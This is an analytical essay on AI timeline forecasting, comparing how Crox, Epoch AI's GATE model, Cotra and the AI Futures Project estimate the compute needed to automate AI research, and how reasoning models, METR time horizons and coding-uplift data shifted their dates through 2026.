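A model with an automated share of 1% has all six orders of magnitude of compute remaining, and a model at 20% has four. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the automated share by the same factor between those points, a model at 2.5% has about 5.4 remaining. Multiplying 1e27 by 10^5.4 gives about 2.4e32, close to Crox's rounded figure.

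### Taking o1 out of the calculation

The same formula shows how much depends on each input.

| Share of AI research tasks automated | Requirement if o1 (1e27) is the example | Requirement if Claude 3.5 Sonnet (5e26) is the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1e33 | 5e32 |
| 2.5% | 2.4e32 | 1.2e32 |
| 5% | 8e31 | 4e31 |
| 10% | 3e31 | 1.5e31 |

Basing the estimate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of o1 halves the compute requirement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no reasoning training, and o1 raised the estimate because its effective compute figure is larger. If two models automate the same share of tasks and one embodies twice as much effective compute, an estimate based on that one makes automation look harder.

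o1 could have lowered the requirement only by automating more than its compute predicted. On Crox's curve, a model with twice Claude's effective compute should automate about 3.9% of tasks if Claude automates 2.5%. Crox gave both models the same share, which rules out any advantage for o1 from the start.

Crox derived his 1e27 for o1 from a price, which depends on profit margins and running costs as well as on size, so it doesn't measure the reasoning gain either. He did not apply a compute-equivalent gain like Ho and Berg's. Had he multiplied o1's effective compute by ten and left the share at 2.5%, the requirement would also have risen tenfold, leaving the same distance to cover.

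The judged share of tasks that models can already automate matters far more. Raising it from 1% to 10% cuts the requirement 34-fold. On Davidson's figures, a model needs 1e30 effective FLOP to automate 1% of tasks. Crox judged that models with 1e27 could already do this, which accounts for most of the reduction because it lowers the requirement from 1e36 to 1e33 by itself. Choosing 2.5% instead of 1% lowers it by a further factor of about four.

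Some of that judgement may have been due to o1. Suppose Crox would have said 1% after seeing only Claude, and raised this to 2.5% after seeing o1. The requirement would have been 5e32 without o1 and 2.4e32 with it, so o1 would account for a factor of two in a total reduction of several thousandfold. o1 could have played a much larger part only if he would otherwise have put the ordinary models of 2024 well below 1%, which is hard to reconcile with Claude's result on RE-Bench.

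The new growth rates do not account for reasoning models, since Epoch AI's estimate of 3x a year for algorithmic progress is based on pre-training data that end in 2023. Crox says he did not examine o1-style inference scaling or reinforcement learning on synthetic data in depth. But he thought the step from o1 to o3 might mean much faster algorithmic progress, perhaps 10x a year or more, in which case events could resemble his most aggressive scenario.

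At constant rates, and with no help from AI, covering 5.4 orders of magnitude takes five years at 12x a year. If algorithms improve 10x a year and physical compute still grows 4x, it takes a little under three and a half. Faster growth from reasoning models could therefore have brought his dates forward by about a year and a half, but he left this out of the central case. A shift that large would also have required the pace from o1 to o3 to continue for years, which is unlikely given the limits on reinforcement learning compute.

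### How firm the lower requirement is

Crox's three scenarios vary the automated share, the gap and the growth rates together. He doesn't state a requirement for the aggressive scenario, so the table's figure comes from the formula above, with the gap shrunk evenly.

| Scenario | Share automated in 2024 | Gap from 1% to 100% | Requirement | Growth of inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
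| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 orders | About 2e30 | Stays at recent rates | End of 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 orders | 2e32 | Slows modestly | 2027 or 2028 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 orders | 1e35 | Slows sharply | 2035 or 2036 |

The conservative requirement is only ten times lower than Davidson's, because a gap two orders of magnitude larger and a slightly lower share cancel almost all of the reduction.

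Widening the gap also has the opposite effect from before. Davidson's model fixes the top of the range, so a wider gap makes automation start earlier. AI then begins helping with research sooner, which brings full automation closer. Crox fixed the bottom of the range, so a wider gap pushes the top further away.

The gap may be wider than Davidson assumed. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a prepublication review of his report, argues that several of his estimates are lower bounds, so he should have used the largest instead of averaging them. The reviewer also thought the range of skill within one field, such as Go, had little relevance, because the gap is supposed to measure the distance between the easiest and hardest kinds of paid work. If language tasks alone span four orders of magnitude, and tasks learned by reinforcement learning require another four, the total could exceed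 eight. Crox uses eight in his conservative case.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's gains on mathematics took so little compute that they are some evidence against such a large penalty for reinforcement learning. This is probably the best argument that reasoning models should lower a compute requirement like Crox's, because it narrows the gap itself. But it applies only to short problems with checkable answers, and the top of the gap consists of long projects without checkable answers.

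The same review also gives a reason to expect a lower requirement, which is that the Transformer's advantage over older networks grows with scale. The reviewer calculated that measuring this advantage at 1e24 FLOP would underestimate its size at 1e36 FLOP by a factor of about 150. Over the 5.4 orders of magnitude in Crox's central case, the factor would be about nine. It is unknown whether reasoning training also becomes more valuable with scale, although the larger base model in Khatri and colleagues' experiments learned much more efficiently.

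Crox's calculation also mixes two measures. He estimated the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, whereas Davidson's gap describes tasks across the whole economy. In Davidson's model, AI can do 20% of AI research tasks when it can do about 6% of economic tasks. If that ratio holds at lower levels, 2.5% of research tasks corresponds to 0.75% of economic tasks, and the compute required to fully automate the economy rises to about 1.6e33. That is six or seven times the central figure, but at growth of 12x a year it would delay the date by only about nine months.

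### GATE's default requirement

*GATE* (2025), a technical paper that came out six months after o1, describes an imaginary planner who invests the world's output in chips, research and ordinary capital. The planner divides the resulting compute between training AI and running it. Automation raises output, which pays for more compute.

The share of tasks that AI can automate depends on effective compute C:

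share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) ÷ (log T − log C₀)

T is the compute required to automate every task, f₀ is the share of tasks automated at the start, and C₀ is the compute level above which more compute automates more tasks. Below C₀ the share stays at f₀, which is 10% by default. That figure is based on the historical importance of computing in the economy and includes much older automation, so it doesn't conflict with Crox's 2.5%.

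By default, T is 10^36.5, or about 3e36, with a plausible range from 1e33 to 1e41. The paper describes the default value as a rough central estimate from Cotra, and reasoning models played no part in it. Epoch AI's online documentation gives the same number and explanation.

Epoch AI may even have raised the requirement unintentionally. Cotra's figures are based on 2020 algorithms, while GATE measures effective FLOP relative to 2025, when each operation achieved more. Over five years, software efficiency would improve by a factor of 14 at the 70% a year assumed in GATE, or by about 240 at the 3x a year Epoch AI measured for language models. Neither the paper nor the documentation describes a conversion. If there was none, the same number of FLOP represents a requirement 14 to 240 times higher in GATE than in Cotra's report.

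The difference in base years also makes the disagreement with Crox look smaller than it is. His requirement of 2e32 assumes 2022 algorithms. With algorithms improving 3x a year, that is equivalent to about 7e30 in GATE's units, which puts the two requirements more than five orders of magnitude apart, although both date from 2025.

GATE's formula does not allow the kind of revision Crox made. With the default settings, C₀ is about 4e30 effective FLOP, and the largest training run at the start of the simulation is 5e25. Every model up to that time therefore lies on the flat part of the curve, where the automated share cannot be used to estimate T. If o1 had automated a third of all research tasks, a user could have entered a higher starting share, but this would not have lowered the model's compute requirement.

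However, the unchanged default is weak evidence about what Epoch AI's researchers believed. The documentation warns that GATE's results are conditional on its assumptions and are not the organisation's forecasts. It also lists the requirement among the parameters that matter most. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the launch announcement, mentions a plainly unrealistic result in which the planner, under the default settings, immediately puts 20% of the world's output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI.

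### How the two models exchange training for running compute

Reasoning models do appear in the launch announcement, as the example of how more compute at run time can automate more tasks. GATE represents this with

extended capability = C_T × ι^(1/m)

C_T is the effective compute of the largest training run, and ι is the factor by which running compute increases. The slope m is the number of orders of magnitude of running compute that substitute for one order of magnitude of training compute. In the paper's example, m is 2, so a model trained with 1e30 FLOP and given 100 times the running compute performs like one trained with 1e31 FLOP.

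The two settings for trading training compute against runtime compute come from Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 work. The slope is 2, with a range from 1 to 4, so replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes two orders of magnitude of runtime compute. Runtime compute can increase by a factor (ι) of up to 100,000, which can replace up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute. Full automation therefore becomes possible with a training run of 1e34 FLOP instead of the stated requirement of 3e36 FLOP.

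A second formula sets the price. If the task needs more training compute than the model has had, the compute for one year's work by one AI worker is

running compute = (training compute the task needs ÷ C_T)^m × minimum for the task

The minimum compute needed to run one AI worker rises from 1e15 FLOP a year for the easiest task to 1e24 for the hardest. After a training run of 1e34 FLOP, the model has had too little training for the hardest task, which requires about 316 times as much. Each worker on that task therefore needs 100,000 times the minimum, or 1e29 FLOP a year. GATE assumes that the whole world had a tenth of that, 1e28 FLOP a year, for running AI at the start of 2025. Computers performing 1e34 FLOP a year could support 100,000 such workers. If the developer trained a model with the 3e36 FLOP that the hardest task requires, the same computers could support ten billion.

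The reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved a threefold gain by using 10 to 20 times as many tokens, which implies a slope between 2 and 2.6, close to Epoch AI's default. The 100,000-fold limit has no comparable support. Villalobos and Atkinson thought such large exchanges were possible only where answers are easy to check, but GATE allows them for every task, including the hardest.

Davidson's model has the same kind of exchange. His illustration, a tenth of the training for 100 times the compute per task, is GATE's formula with a slope of 2. With his limit on the saving, the training needed for full automation is

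smallest sufficient training run = requirement ÷ 10^k, with k between 1 and 3

Reducing 1e36 by one to three orders of magnitude gives a range of 1e33 to 1e35, and GATE's default reduction of 2.5 orders is towards the generous end. With Crox's requirement, the range would be 2e29 to 2e31. Neither of his two main changes concerned GATE's 2.5-order default.

Davidson had switched the exchange off in the version the pre-publication reviewer saw. The reviewer thought it should be on, because developers would certainly use it and the results were very sensitive to it. Davidson had written that experiments supported an exchange of only a few orders of magnitude, but that theory seemed to allow an almost unlimited one. The reviewer disagreed about the theory and had worked out a version in which the exchange stopped at about three orders of magnitude. So a limit of the size now in use was under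 discussion well before o1.

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE, asked for a clearer justification of the idea that a bigger model needs less compute to do a difficult task, since bigger models usually use more compute per token. The formula can account for this if the slope counts operations instead of tokens, because it then includes the extra compute. Golub wanted the paper to explain how that would work.

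Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose comments Epoch AI published, asked whether including inference compute made any difference. On the default settings, it greatly changes when the last task becomes possible, because it reduces the compute needed for the training run by 2.5 orders of magnitude. It probably affects output much less, since workers at the limit are so expensive. Greenblatt also found GATE's 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than his own median expectation, and noted that the model doesn't set aside compute for AI research experiments. This is a serious omission for anyone using GATE to estimate when AI research will be automated, because experiments compete for the same chips.

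### Explaining the error in Cotra's forecast

Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, which Alexander no longer considers plausible. He finds that she and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computing but underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting efficiency to improve by about 30% a year when Epoch AI's figure is 200%. By his count, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, compared with a measured 10.7x.

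Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on the other main ones. Her main source measured how much compute image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. By 2019 they needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no model can yet do. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy target and efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks.

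He counts only two breaks in the history of AI progress, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024, when test-time compute arrived. He doubts that the second contributed much to Cotra's error, because it affected something she wasn't measuring and was probably too small to show up over so many orders of magnitude.

How small the gain from reasoning looks depends on the period. Progress at 3x a year instead of 1.3x adds 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.8 between 2020 and 2025. Ho and Berg's tenfold gain from reasoning adds one more, which the 3x rate doesn't include. By 2035 the error from the yearly rate would reach 5.4 orders of magnitude, while the gain from reasoning would still be one. Alexander is therefore right that the gain is small in a forecast that reaches into the 2050s, but his review gives reasoning models too little weight in explaining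 why AI in 2025 was ahead of Cotra's expectations.

The review also overstates the effect of the growth figures. Alexander writes that Davidson's model produces a date of 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. In Crox's runs, those numbers produce late 2034, and only the lower compute requirement brings the date before 2030. Alexander concludes that one badly estimated parameter can ruin a forecast, but leaves out the lower requirement, which moved Crox's date the most.

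He is similarly unconcerned about the requirement itself. He thinks Cotra's highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and that the choice of horizon length matters little across twelve orders of magnitude. But that choice spreads Cotra's neural-network medians over seven orders of magnitude, more than the total correction for algorithmic progress up to 2035.

One published reply disputes Alexander's reading of 2024. Earlier GPT generations each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, while GPT-5 probably used at most ten times as much as GPT-4. If GPT-5 was still a full generation better, a factor of at least ten must have come from something other than training compute. The reply attributes it to test-time compute. This factor is about the size of Ho and Berg's estimate, but it depends on whether GPT-5 was a full generation better, which is a matter of opinion.

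According to one defence of Cotra, test-time compute did provide about two years of progress at almost no cost, but will probably provide little more, because long thinking soon costs more than hiring people. The two-year figure assumes a tenfold gain and Davidson's average growth rate. With growth of 12x a year, the same gain is worth only 11 months.

The disagreement goes back to an objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, made to Cotra's report. He expected a new paradigm to make her calculation obsolete, and he did not think it could be treated as ordinary algorithmic progress. Alexander replies that no such paradigm had appeared by 2026 and that the scaling trends had mostly held. Davidson's reviewer worried more specifically that chain of thought already looked like a qualitative advance that AlexNet-style efficiency measurements could not capture, and would not have been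 shocked if a similar new trick had led to full automation within a few years. The concern about measurement was well founded for measures based on loss, although Epoch AI's benchmark comparisons could still express o1's advantage as a multiple of training compute.

The reply to Alexander also criticizes Cotra's averaging. Combining several estimates reduces error when each is a noisy measurement of the same quantity, but it doesn't help if the method that produced them no longer addresses the question. The reply gives the example of the evolutionary anchor, in which nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation. Alexander answers that the average barely changes if Cotra keeps only her most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days. That answers the objection about worms but not Crox's result, because he dropped the biological anchors, started from what the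 models of 2024 could do, and reached a requirement nearly four orders of magnitude lower.

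## Forecasts that infer the requirement from task length

Crox based his estimate of the requirement on his judgement that 2024 models could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead uses METR's measured trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Its forecasters extend the trend to the task length they think an Automated Coder would need to handle, and treat the effective compute at that point as the requirement. They argue that by 2025 benchmark trends were better evidence about the requirement than comparisons with the human brain.

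Reasoning models could directly change a compute requirement inferred from task length, because METR's task-length trend sped up in 2024, the year OpenAI released o1. The forecasters had to decide whether the faster trend meant that automation needs less effective compute than they had thought or that effective compute was growing faster.

### METR's time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on research engineering tasks from RE-Bench, software tasks from a larger collection called HCAST, and 66 new shorter tasks. METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The AI Futures Model uses the 80% horizon, which is shorter.

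METR first estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it published a revised task set, Time Horizon 1.1, with more long tasks.

| METR estimate | Doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3x |
| Time Horizon 1.1, from 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6x |
| Time Horizon 1.1, from 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Time Horizon 1.1, from 2024 | 89 days | 17x |

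*METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about 10x a year, up from 3x a year before 2024. Forecasters mostly use a doubling time of about four months, or 8x a year. In March 2026 METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. Even if the correction applied only to the newest model, the 89-day figure would increase by only a few days.

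The horizons are much less certain than their growth rate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at the recent rate. The interval is wide because the model had nearly saturated the test. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. In May, METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to add. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

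*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a later re-analysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time, and the check could not rule this out.

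Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long tasks take humans with how hard they are for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours took a much larger improvement.

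The frontier crossed the easy range just as reasoning models arrived. In METR's January figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in early 2025. Part of the apparent speed-up around o1 may therefore be due to the measure. But the measure can't explain the growth over the following year, when the longest measured horizon rose from one hour to about twelve, well outside that range.

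### From release dates to effective compute

METR plots horizons against release dates. The AI Futures Model needs them against effective compute, so that the forecast responds if investment slows or AI starts to speed up research. To convert one into the other, the modellers simulate how effective compute would have grown with only human researchers, and match each date on METR's chart to an amount. The slope of the new line is

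orders of magnitude per doubling = orders of magnitude of effective compute a year × doubling time in years

Multiplying this by the number of doublings still needed gives the distance to the requirement. The base also differs from Davidson's because the model measures effective compute relative to present-day training methods, not those of 2020 or 2022.

If task length has a constant doubling time and effective compute grows at a constant rate, converting task length into compute does not change the forecast date. Ten doublings at four months each take 40 months, whatever amount of compute the modeller assigns to them. The date therefore comes from the trend, whereas in Davidson's model and GATE it follows from a requirement the modeller chooses. In a task-length forecast, the requirement matters only if effective compute later grows faster or slower than it did while METR collected the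 data.

The modellers' preferred trend is superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes a smaller increase in effective compute than the last. They reason that an AI able to outperform people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. Suppose the first doubling takes d orders of magnitude and each later one takes 90% as much as the one before. Then n doublings take

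d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

This total can never exceed 10d, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite amount of compute.

The shape of the trend determines how much the choice of required horizon matters. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, initially set the required horizon at three years of human work at 80% reliability. His colleague Eli Lifland set it at about 130 years. On an exponential trend, going from a horizon of one work year to one of 130 years takes seven more doublings, or 7d. On the illustrative trend above, which starts from five hours, the same increase takes only about 2.1d. Forecasters who agree that the trend is superexponential can therefore disagree a hundredfold about the required horizon and still have fairly similar compute requirements, but many forecasters don't agree that it is superexponential.

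### A work month at two doubling times

A simple exponential example shows how the 2024 speed-up affects the requirement. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone requires a horizon of 167 hours, or one work month. The horizon would have to grow 33-fold, which is about five doublings.

The five doublings take about 35 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and about 20 if it doubles every four. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it increases by a factor of about 825 in 35 months and about 46 in 20. The compute requirement therefore seems to fall 18-fold just because the horizon doubles faster.

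That conclusion assumes that effective compute grew at the same rate under both trends. If reasoning training made effective compute grow faster, the same horizons correspond to more of it.

| Doubling time | Growth of effective compute a year | Months to a work-month horizon | Effective compute needed, relative to the five-hour model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 10x | 35 | About 900x |
| 4 months | 10x | 20 | About 50x |
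| 4 months | 24x | 20 | About 200x |
| 4 months | 56x | 20 | About 900x |

In the last row, faster growth in supply explains the whole speed-up, so the requirement is unchanged but the milestone still arrives 15 months sooner.

The third row is close to published measurements. Ho and colleagues' estimate for algorithms, which includes reasoning models, is 6x a year. Multiplying this by the 4x annual growth in physical compute gives 24x a year. In a comment, Lifland put the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at four orders of magnitude of effective compute in the AI Futures Model's terms. OpenAI released the two about 29 months apart, so his figure implies even faster growth, roughly 45x a year. The figure is rough, but it suggests that the speed-up reduced the AI Futures Model's requirement by much less than a factor of 18.

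A less careful estimate gives a similar answer. One forecaster asked o3 to guess the effective compute of OpenAI's models, compared the guesses with METR's horizons, and estimated that a one-month horizon would take about 3.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than o3. That is about half an order of magnitude per doubling, closer to the first and last rows than to the second. The forecaster warned that the exercise "doesn't really make sense", and it is at best a weak check.

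Combining 50x from the second row with growth of 56x a year from the last row implies reaching the work-month horizon in about 12 months, whereas the trend itself implies 20. The discrepancy is another form of the double counting in the earlier tenfold example.

### Kokotajlo's reading of the faster trend

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for Automated Coder was late 2029, assuming a superexponential trend. Switching to an exponential trend and leaving his other settings unchanged moved the date to 2034. If the doubling time stayed at the roughly four months that "seems to characterize the RL era", the exponential trend gave 2030 instead. He doubted that the other settings should stay the same, because the time horizon required for Automated Coder means something different on an exponential trend.

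He considered two explanations for the faster pace. The first was that the superexponential rise had begun, in which case horizons would soon increase very rapidly. He thought this plausible but unlikely, because progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, where there is no theoretical reason to expect superexponential growth. He favoured the second explanation, that companies had begun to expand reinforcement learning rapidly in 2024 and would have to slow down once it made up most of training compute. He expected growth to return towards its long-run average, starting either around the time he wrote or when reinforcement learning reached that share. *METR Time Horizons* also forecasts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

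Kokotajlo's explanation corresponds to the last row with an end date in the table. If effective compute grows 56x a year for six more months and then 10x a year, the work-month horizon would take about 31 months to reach, much closer to the original 35 than to 20. If the second row is right and the requirement fell, growth of 10x a year is enough to sustain the fast trend, and the horizon still arrives in 20 months. Both readings fit the data from 2024 and 2025, but they imply different dates once reinforcement learning slows.

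The kinds of tasks on which models improved fit his explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, although Epoch AI had too little data from before reasoning models to rule it out.

### Test-time compute and the cost condition

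A commenter on the model objected that companies were scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points, and that longer thinking has to be paid for every time someone uses the model. Lifland answered that he had accounted for this in his uncertainty about the doubling time. His median was 5.5 months, slower than the recent trend. He also thought a large majority of the relevant recent gains had not come from test-time compute, and said he would have chosen a longer doubling time if he had believed otherwise.

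His evidence was METR's chart of performance against the number of tokens used. GPT-4o levelled off at a time horizon of about ten minutes, while GPT-5 passed two hours at its largest token budget. GPT-5 cost somewhat more on ten-minute tasks, but on two-hour tasks no practical number of tokens would have let GPT-4o match it. He also pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 reached high scores on a software benchmark with about a fifth of the tokens that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had needed two months earlier.

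The GPT-4o comparison shows that extra thinking time can't make up for worse training, which agrees with the limits on substitution that Snell and colleagues found. It does not show how much of GPT-5's advantage would remain if GPT-5 could write only as many tokens as GPT-4o. Ord examined that question for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and attributed most of its gain to longer thinking. The Opus comparison supports Lifland better because it shows developers getting the same score with less thinking by the model.

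The definition of Automated Coder limits how much test-time compute can advance the date. Working alone, the AI must be as productive as the company's human coders would be without AI, and it may use no more than 5% of the company's compute. If a system reached that productivity in 2031 but needed more than 5% of the compute until 2035, the model's date would be 2035.

Suppose a company has a million chips and 1,000 coders. Five percent of the chips is 50,000, or 50 for each coder. If a model thinks for so long that replacing one coder takes 500 chips, it needs ten times as many as the condition allows. At Denain's rate of falling costs, that would delay meeting the condition by a little over a year.

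METR's horizons have no such limit, so a trend driven by ever longer thinking would give too early a date. Unlike Davidson's model and GATE, the model has no exchange rate between training and test-time compute, so the forecaster has to allow for this tradeoff when choosing the doubling time. Lifland's view that test-time compute played a small part is therefore an important assumption behind his date, though it is not expressed as a number.

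### Why the December forecast moved later

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors had published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid automation, in April 2025. Its milestone was the superhuman coder, which is more demanding than Automated Coder because it requires many fast copies of a top programmer. With Lifland's median settings, the time-horizon version of the old model predicted this milestone in January 2027 on a superexponential trend and September 2028 on an exponential one. The new model predicted December 2031. The forecasters divide the larger difference, of about five years, as follows:

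| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before the milestone | About 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiments now need compute as well as labour | About 1 year |
| New estimates of settings, mostly for the horizon trend | About 1 year |

The first change accounts for each algorithmic improvement being harder to find than the last, so that a speed-up from AI fades unless the research effort keeps growing. The old model wrongly assumed that if AI doubled the pace of software research, algorithms would go on improving twice as fast indefinitely. It also overestimated, partly because of a bug, how much AI systems only part of the way to the milestone would speed up research.

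Only 0.6 years of the delay clearly came from new measurements of AI. The 80% horizon had grown more slowly than the old settings predicted, although the estimate left out a strong result for Claude Opus 4.5 on the 50% horizon. Most of the move from 2027 to 2031 came from changes in how the forecast modeled AI's contribution to research before it can do all the coding, which affects how quickly effective compute grows. The move is therefore not evidence that reasoning models had disappointed, or that automating coding takes more compute than the forecasters had thought.

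### Shorter forecasts in April 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because of new evidence. The forecasters adopted Time Horizon 1.1 and added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizons had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

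Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The update includes no calculation for the change. In December he had asked whether a horizon of one month would be enough or one of 100 years would be needed, a range of ten doublings.

A rough exponential calculation shows how much each of his changes mattered. If the 80% horizon is one hour and a work year is 2,000 hours, a three-year requirement is about 12.6 doublings away and a one-year requirement is about 11.

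| Required horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 69 months | 50 months |
| 1 year | 60 months | 44 months |

Lowering the required horizon accounts for six to nine of the 25 months saved, and the faster doubling time accounts for the rest. Kokotajlo's superexponential trend gives different dates, but the doubling time probably mattered more there too. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, removing 1.6 doublings lowers the compute requirement by a factor of about three to five. This reduction in what a forecaster thought automation needed came from a model's performance rather than a change in accounting method. Opus 4.6 was a reasoning model, but it came out 17 months after o1 and had many other improvements, so o1's training method can explain only part of that performance.

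The update also cites evidence from outside the benchmark. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after release. Events had also unfolded about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, and that pace alone would put the arrival of Automated Coder in 2028.

### From horizons to coding uplift

By August 2026 the forecasters no longer wanted to rely on horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say the method has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and disagreement about the superexponential trend leads to very different dates. They added two other ways to set the compute requirement. One uses the leading AI company's revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's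 software engineers. They gave uplift the most weight.

In the simple version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median settings were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone around May 2028. In the full model, the forecaster's estimates of present uplift and its growth also determine the effective compute at which AI can do all the coding.

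The uplift data are less reliable than METR's time horizons. The uplift reported in Anthropic's employee surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, but the first figure is the median for 30 heavy users and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. A METR study had measured only 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. All three methods gave similar dates. The forecasters found this mildly reassuring but acknowledged that they might have chosen settings that favoured their existing views.

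Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original study of time horizons, had already built a smaller model, which METR's progress report describes as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. His model forecasts when AI research will be almost fully automated, rather than when an Automated Coder will arrive. Kwa argued to Lifland that data on uplift could narrow the range of forecast dates considerably. Lifland doubted this because so little was known about current uplift or the shape of its trend. Six months later, Lifland gave uplift the most weight in his own forecast, though his reason was that the level needed for an Automated Coder is clearer for uplift than for time horizons.

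Kwa also assumed that additional coding labour helps less than it does in the AI Futures Model. That model raises parallel coding labour to the power of one half, so ten times as much labour counts as about 3.2 times as much working in sequence. Kwa used an exponent between roughly 0.1 and 0.3, so the same increase counts as only 1.3 to 2 times as much. With a lower exponent, automated coding speeds up the growth of effective compute less, and the date moves later for any given requirement.

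The August update also corrected the conversion from dates to effective compute. The earlier version calculated the growth of effective compute as if human researchers were working alone. Growth is faster once AI speeds up research, so each doubling of the horizon takes more effective compute than the earlier version calculated. The AI Futures Project notes that the old method made the milestone look too close. The error is equivalent to using the second row of the work-month table when a lower row is correct.

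The same update calls the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught", and the project's website now displays Epoch AI's capability index by default. The modellers define that index as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, so the underlying mathematics hardly changes.

### Whether progress slowed

Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. Eleven months later, the leading companies' benchmark results showed little sign of one. Cotra guessed in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but in March she called her forecast much too conservative. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reversed an earlier expectation that progress would be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025.

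The strongest evidence is METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes unreleased models. The blogger thezvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone could fit an unchanged rate with a single jump at Claude Mythos.

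METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI's help with research. So Kokotajlo may have been right that reinforcement learning would run into limits but wrong about the overall pace, because another source of progress replaced it. There are no public figures for reinforcement learning compute from which to determine whether it did run into limits.

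In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive of their August distributions had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher, able to replace all of a company's human researchers, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

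Time horizons play little part in the new forecast. The forecasters extrapolated AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, which gave a date of July or September 2027. They also kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched the 1.7x figure, which gave a median of February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a 1.2x speed-up in May. They describe their search for the model's errors as highly preliminary. According to METR, the change is in how fast effective compute grows, which by itself is no reason to think that automating research requires less of it.

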